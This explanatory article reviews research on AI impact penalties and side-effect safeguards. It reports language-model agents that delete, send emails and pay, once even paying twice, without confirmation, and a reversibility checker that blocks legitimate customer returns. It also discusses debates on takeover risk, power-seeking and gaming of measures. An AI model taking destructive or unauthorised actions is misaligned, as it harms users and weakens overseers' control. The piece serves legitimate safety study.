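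A model with 4 billion parameters took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. It usually asked before deleting something, but rarely before sending an email. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it took no destructive actions without confirmation, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

The researchers then tested it in an online shop, with 17 tools it had never seen and 547 tasks. The original model took 7 unconfirmed destructive actions. Two versions trained on slightly different collections of examples completed more tasks but took 37 and 24 such actions. The trained versions paid without asking in roughly half or more of the 28 tasks that involved a purchase. In one case, the agent paid a second time after the user questioned the wording of its answer.

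This may be because the models never saw the effect labels during training. They seem to have learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before doing anything irreversible, like the agent that learns to seek red things because its goal was always red. Showing a model the labels and renaming some of the office tools during training reduced violations only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. Another version, trained on pairs of good and bad actions, made only 5 violations, but its success rate in the shop fell to 67%, below the untrained model's 74%.

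The pattern was similar in three other small models, whose violations in the shop rose from 1 or 2 before training to between 6 and 45 afterwards. Part of that increase may be because they completed few shop tasks before training and so had fewer chances to do harm. That explanation doesn't fit the 4-billion-parameter model, which already succeeded at about three-quarters of the tasks before training. Larger models may generalise better, but these results clearly show the risk of testing a safety habit only with the tools that a model trained on.

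### Refusing what nobody can undo

A separate program can also check each action before the agent takes it, and this check doesn't depend on what the model has learned. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program on agents that handle customer requests. For every tool that changes something, a person records whether another action can reverse the change. The program looks for a sequence of actions that would undo what the agent is about to do, and scores it from 0 to 1.

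An exact reversal keeps its full weight, which reflects how sure the person is that the reversal works. A reversal with a cost, such as a cancellation fee, scores

weight × (1 − loss).

For example, if the weight is 0.95 and the fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855. If the fee counts as a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76. Actions with lasting effects outside the system score 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The program blocks the agent's action if that score is below 0.80, so it would allow the booking with the smaller fee and block the other.

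Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 150 runs for each combination of model and task type. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 out of a maximum of 1, but the two strongest did worse. Five of the six models did worse on the retail tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B's average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

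The retail results show the omelette problem in practice. The program often stopped agents from returning or exchanging goods because it classified these actions as irreversible effects on the outside world, but a return may be what the customer wants. Like the unreachability penalty in the gridworlds, a reversibility check can't distinguish a mistake from an irreversible action that the task requires.

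Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested a version that recognised only exact reversals. Their airline rules contained none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It still improved one model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in separate runs. Weak agents may benefit because blocking prevents their mistakes. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that task reward doesn't directly measure prevented harm, and they didn't check whether the blocked actions would have hurt anyone.

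### Who decides what counts as harm

Most of these safeguards depend on human judgements about harm, so they aren't value-agnostic in Turner's sense. The penalty in the favours experiment counts failures in tests that specify what the absent teams need. Kovalenko and Redchych label sending an email as destructive because the recipients will have read it, although it only adds one message to the mailbox. In *POLAR*, a person decides how large a loss each fee represents. The SafeLife experiments, by contrast, used an auxiliary goal that nobody had chosen.

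These judgements are much easier to supply than a full account of human values, as Krakovna expected of a useful impact measure. Kovalenko and Redchych needed only a few labels for each tool. But such a safeguard protects only what somebody thought to write down, which is the problem that led researchers to impact measures.

A list of tools is at least shorter than a list of every possible kind of damage, and it works for an agent with 18 office tools. But many programming agents have a tool that runs any command on a computer. That tool can display a file or erase a disk, so no single label describes its effects, and something has to judge each command separately.

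## Researchers' judgements on whether a working penalty would help

Even an impact measure that judged every command correctly might do little to make advanced AI safe. Turner raised this possibility in the 2019 discussion that began with Habryka's note on his grant. He asked for reasons to be pessimistic and promised not to argue back. Seven people posted answers, and Turner added a comment by Paul Christiano and his own list, which he had written in five minutes.

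These replies can't show how common any of the views were, because they came from a small group of people who chose to answer a one-sided question. One commenter advised Turner to spend equal time looking for reasons to be optimistic. Habryka's note was also more mixed than his doubts suggest. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have recommended such a large grant if other researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the work.

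### Whether a catastrophe would be a side effect

Christiano doubted that the worst outcomes would come from an AI that was meant to have a small effect but had a large one. He expected AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people had to rely on AI to get anything done and could no longer choose their future. This might take months or years. If it ended in a sudden disaster, he thought it would be because people barely understood what was happening and felt they had no time to stop.

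In that situation, people would want AI to do things with large effects, such as negotiating agreements or improving institutions. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the intended ones. A limit on each system might not help either. Suppose a penalty stops any one AI from taking over more than 0.1% of a government's decisions. A thousand such systems could together take over all the decisions without any one exceeding its limit.

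He did describe one situation in which people would need low impact. Everyone would have the technology to transform the world quickly but would have decided not to, and the main danger would be doing it by accident. He thought this was unlikely, though somebody very pessimistic about other approaches might still see it as the best hope.

Krakovna saw more catastrophes as side effects. On AXRP in May 2021, she gave the standard example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, where losing the Earth is a side effect. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of work by DeepMind researchers, makes the related argument that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, but easier to make sure that it could still pursue the right goal later.

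These are forecasts about how AI will develop, so no test of an impact measure can settle them. Christiano's forecast is a good reason not to make a penalty the main safeguard, but a weaker reason to have none, because people could face both gradual drift and sudden accidents. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents with a narrow task caused sudden harm of the kind penalties are meant to prevent. But the attack was very different from the catastrophe Christiano was discussing.

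### Whether the problem can be solved separately

Vaniver, another participant, argued that splitting a problem in two helps only if each part can be solved without the other. Low impact seemed to Vaniver a bit like politeness, such as walking on the pavement in a way that doesn't startle birds. Vaniver thought someone who had already solved alignment would probably use an impact measure to implement the solution, but finding the measure first wouldn't help solve alignment.

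One reason is that the agent weighs the penalty against the goal. If the goal greatly overvalues something, the agent will accept a large penalty to get it, even if the penalty measures the impact correctly. Suppose a plan has an impact of 50 and the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.1, so the penalty is 5. If the plan is worth 1 to the designers but scores 10 on the goal, the agent still gains 5 by going ahead.

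Armstrong and Levinstein handle this case by capping the value of any task. If the cap is 1, the plan scores at most −4, so the agent does nothing. The goal and the penalty are therefore easier to separate than Vaniver suggests, at least for very large impacts. For smaller ones, the faulty goal still determines which effects outweigh the penalty.

Wei Dai distinguished methods that aim to make AI safe for general use from methods that aim to make it safe enough for reducing the risk of human extinction, which may justify risking some lesser damage. He thought AUP would leave AI unsafe for ordinary work and put it in the second group, so somebody would have to stop people from using such an AI for other purposes. He also thought researchers often fail to say which standard they are aiming for, which can confuse policymakers.

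A later reply to him cited the SafeLife study as new evidence. AUP reduced ordinary damage there, so it can do more than block catastrophes. But it prevented only part of that damage, which wouldn't be good enough for a household robot.

### Competition and the penalty weight

An impact penalty makes AI development slower and more expensive. Turner's list included extra computing, the work of building the penalty, and slower training if developers begin with a very cautious AI and relax the limit in small steps. A developer who skips the penalty could finish sooner. Turner also worried about a world in which people can build powerful AI but can't align it, which is where a penalty would be most useful. In that world, the first developer to drop the penalty or relax it too far could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

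He returned to this on AXRP in September 2021. Even if researchers got the measure exactly right and every developer could set a limit on its AI's impact, each would be under pressure to raise the limit a little, and he expected somebody to raise it too far. If 20 developers decided independently and each had a 95% chance of showing enough restraint, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 36%.

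How much this matters depends on whether developers can agree to hold back. Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether they can in the Future of Life Institute's April 2020 podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. Shah thought that regulation or agreements between companies could work, and pointed out that planes and cars are very safe. He also had the impression that Waymo had been slower than its rivals to deploy self-driving cars, mostly because of safety concerns. Shlegeris replied that unsafe AI could be enormously profitable, so countries without rules would gain a huge advantage. He also argued that if the leading company held back its new system for a year, the next three companies would move up.

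They were discussing the drawbacks of safe AI in general, and any safeguard with such drawbacks faces the same problem. An impact penalty may be especially vulnerable, though, because it works by ruling out some of the most powerful things an AI could do. A safeguard that also made AI more useful would be easier to keep.

Demski made a similar point in 2019. He disliked the idea of giving people a slider with "safety" at one end and "capability" at the other and hoping they would leave it near the safe end. He preferred a method that makes an AI better at doing what people mean, so that departing from the method would make the AI worse in every way. But he accepted that this might be unrealistic, in which case a backup would still be worth having.

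Krakovna warned that, even without competition, developers might trust an impact measure that seemed to work and leave out other safeguards. If the AI then found a way to game the measure, the result could be worse than if nobody had invented it.

### Mild optimisation as an alternative

Demski's preferred backup was mild optimisation, which includes quantilisation. In quantilisation, the AI starts with plans drawn from ordinary behaviour, such as the ways people already do the job. It ranks them by how well they score on the goal and picks one at random from the top share q.

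Picking from the top share can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. Therefore

expected harm ≤ expected harm of ordinary behaviour / q.

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, provided that harm can't be negative. An impact penalty works only for the harm its formula detects.

Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary plans does serious hidden damage, and in the worst case that plan also has the highest score. The table gives upper limits on the risk.

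| Plans the AI picks from | Average rank (percentile) | Chance of damage in one decision | Chance of damage in 100 independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Top 10% | 95 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 1% | 63% |
| Only the best | 100 | 100% | 100% |

With q at 1%, the AI does better than almost anyone who does the job now, and its risk in a single decision is a hundredth of the maximiser's. But the risk adds up over many decisions. The method also can't produce a plan that never occurs in ordinary behaviour, so it doesn't help with tasks that nobody can do yet. Guarantees that depend on a reference policy have the same limitation.

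Demski acknowledged that his objection to sliders also applies to mild optimisation. A lower q makes the AI more capable and more dangerous, so competition could push q down as it could push λ down. He preferred mild optimisation mainly because it doesn't optimise hard for a formula that may be slightly wrong. Both methods need a separate way to get the AI to do what people want.

### Four possible uses for a measure

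Matthew Barnett suspected that some critics were rejecting impact measures for failing to serve a purpose nobody had intended. He described four different purposes they might serve, though he was not necessarily recommending the research.

A penalty could restrain an AI that is still learning what people value. In machine learning, a regulariser is a term that discourages a model from drawing strong conclusions from too little data. An impact penalty could similarly discourage an AI from taking actions with large effects when it has little evidence about human values. At first, the AI might only wash clothes and dishes. As it gathered more evidence, its designers would phase out the penalty, and eventually it might run a company. This would answer Christiano's complaint that people want AI to do things with large effects, but only if the AI can learn what people value, which Barnett wasn't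 very optimistic about.

Developers could also use a penalty only during training and testing. A system might develop a dangerous goal before anyone notices, and a penalty could limit the damage it does in the meantime. Customers would have less reason to avoid the finished product, since it wouldn't have the penalty. But developers would need to see what a system is trying to achieve and add a penalty directly to that goal, and Barnett found it hard to picture how they would do so.

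Most critics seem to have had in mind using a penalty to limit an AI built for a narrow task. An oracle with a good impact penalty would have a reason not to convert the solar system into computers before answering a question. Some people also hoped that such an AI could carry out one important task that gave researchers more time to work on alignment. Barnett was less hopeful, partly because an AI with a penalty might not be able to compete with AIs without one. Shah doubted that a low-impact AI could stop every rival project from building dangerous AI, since that would itself be an enormous impact.

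Finally, studying impact could help people think more clearly, even if nobody used a penalty. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes events that drastically reduce humanity's potential. This fits better with defining impact as a change in what people can achieve than with defining it as physical change.

### Turner's reasons for continuing

By early 2020, Turner mostly agreed with the pessimists about using impact measures to restrain very advanced AI. In an essay posted as TurnTrout on 27 February 2020, he said he was continuing mainly for Barnett's last reason. In the final essay of the same series, he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects in a very wide range of real tasks for AI below human level, and a 25% chance that a simple formula for preventing catastrophes exists.

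His best example of clearer thinking came from a puzzle in his own results. He didn't know why protecting an agent's ability to pursue random goals should prevent side effects that people care about. He explained on AXRP that trying to answer this led him to theorems about power, which he defined as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

Keeping more options open helps with most goals. Suppose an agent has to choose between a road that leads to one final outcome and a road that leads to three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, the best one is on the second road 75% of the time. More power isn't always better, though. For most goals, an agent that can already teleport to every place on Earth except one would waste time by upgrading its teleporter to reach the last place.

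Turner thought these results helped explain why a flawed goal might lead to catastrophe rather than just a slightly bad result. An agent with almost any goal could benefit from taking control away from people.

This seemed to be a success for research on impact. But in October 2024, Turner wrote that although he was proud of the theorems, he sometimes fantasised about retracting the main paper, because it treats reward as the agent's goal and might mislead people about how trained systems behave. The mathematics is still correct, but research meant to reduce confusion may also have added to it, which weakens the case for continuing the research for that purpose alone.

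### How views changed

Shah had been one of the main critics of impact measures, but by April 2020 he was somewhat more open to them. He said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that the work had gone further than people expected. He accepted that a perfect optimiser could get around a penalty. But he said that taking resources and power from people seemed very different in practice from running a company, and that he wouldn't be shocked if a measure could tell the two apart.

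Shlegeris expected any penalty either to fail or to make the AI useless. He suggested asking people to rate how suspicious plans look and rejecting the most suspicious ones. He also doubted that developers would have access to an AI's internal picture of the world, which he thought a penalty would need. If they did have access, they might not need the penalty. Shah disagreed with this last point, but by the end he wasn't sure he was any more optimistic than Shlegeris overall.

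In a written response to the podcast, Turner again distinguished the research from its use. He agreed there was no good account of how impact measures would work for very advanced AI. He said he might change subjects after finishing his doctorate, in about two years.

Krakovna was also moving on to other work by May 2021. She told AXRP that she had begun to study agents' incentives more broadly and wasn't sure how much more she would work on impact measures. She still valued what the research had taught people about side effects and interference, even if nobody ever used a penalty in advanced AI. She thought the test cases from this research could also help check reward functions that an AI learns from people.

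In September 2021, Turner still saw a practical use for AUP in robots that might break things. He was less hopeful about using it for advanced AI, and by then considered it more urgent to make sure a trained system pursues the intended goal at all. His work on low impact ended in June 2022.

His October 2024 reflections went further, saying that the low-impact work had "not yet mattered" for advanced AI. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and simulated games, but it had come from systems that learn language and human concepts. He thought a robot controlled by such a system was very unlikely to break a vase by taking its instructions too literally, though it might break one by accident if it misjudged what would happen. He thought AUP might one day help train agents to check with people before doing anything drastic, but simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

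Tests of language-model agents from 2026 partly support him, since the agents Choudhury and colleagues studied did less harm once they knew what they had broken. But relying on agents to ask permission may not be enough, because the small models Kovalenko and Redchych trained to ask often failed to when using unfamiliar tools.

Turner's research up to September 2025 was on other subjects, such as training language models to ignore misleading cues in a prompt. Other researchers have kept using his idea. It appears in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) and in Overman and Bayati's self-adjusting penalty (2026). Neither approach relies on the penalty alone to make a flawed goal safe.
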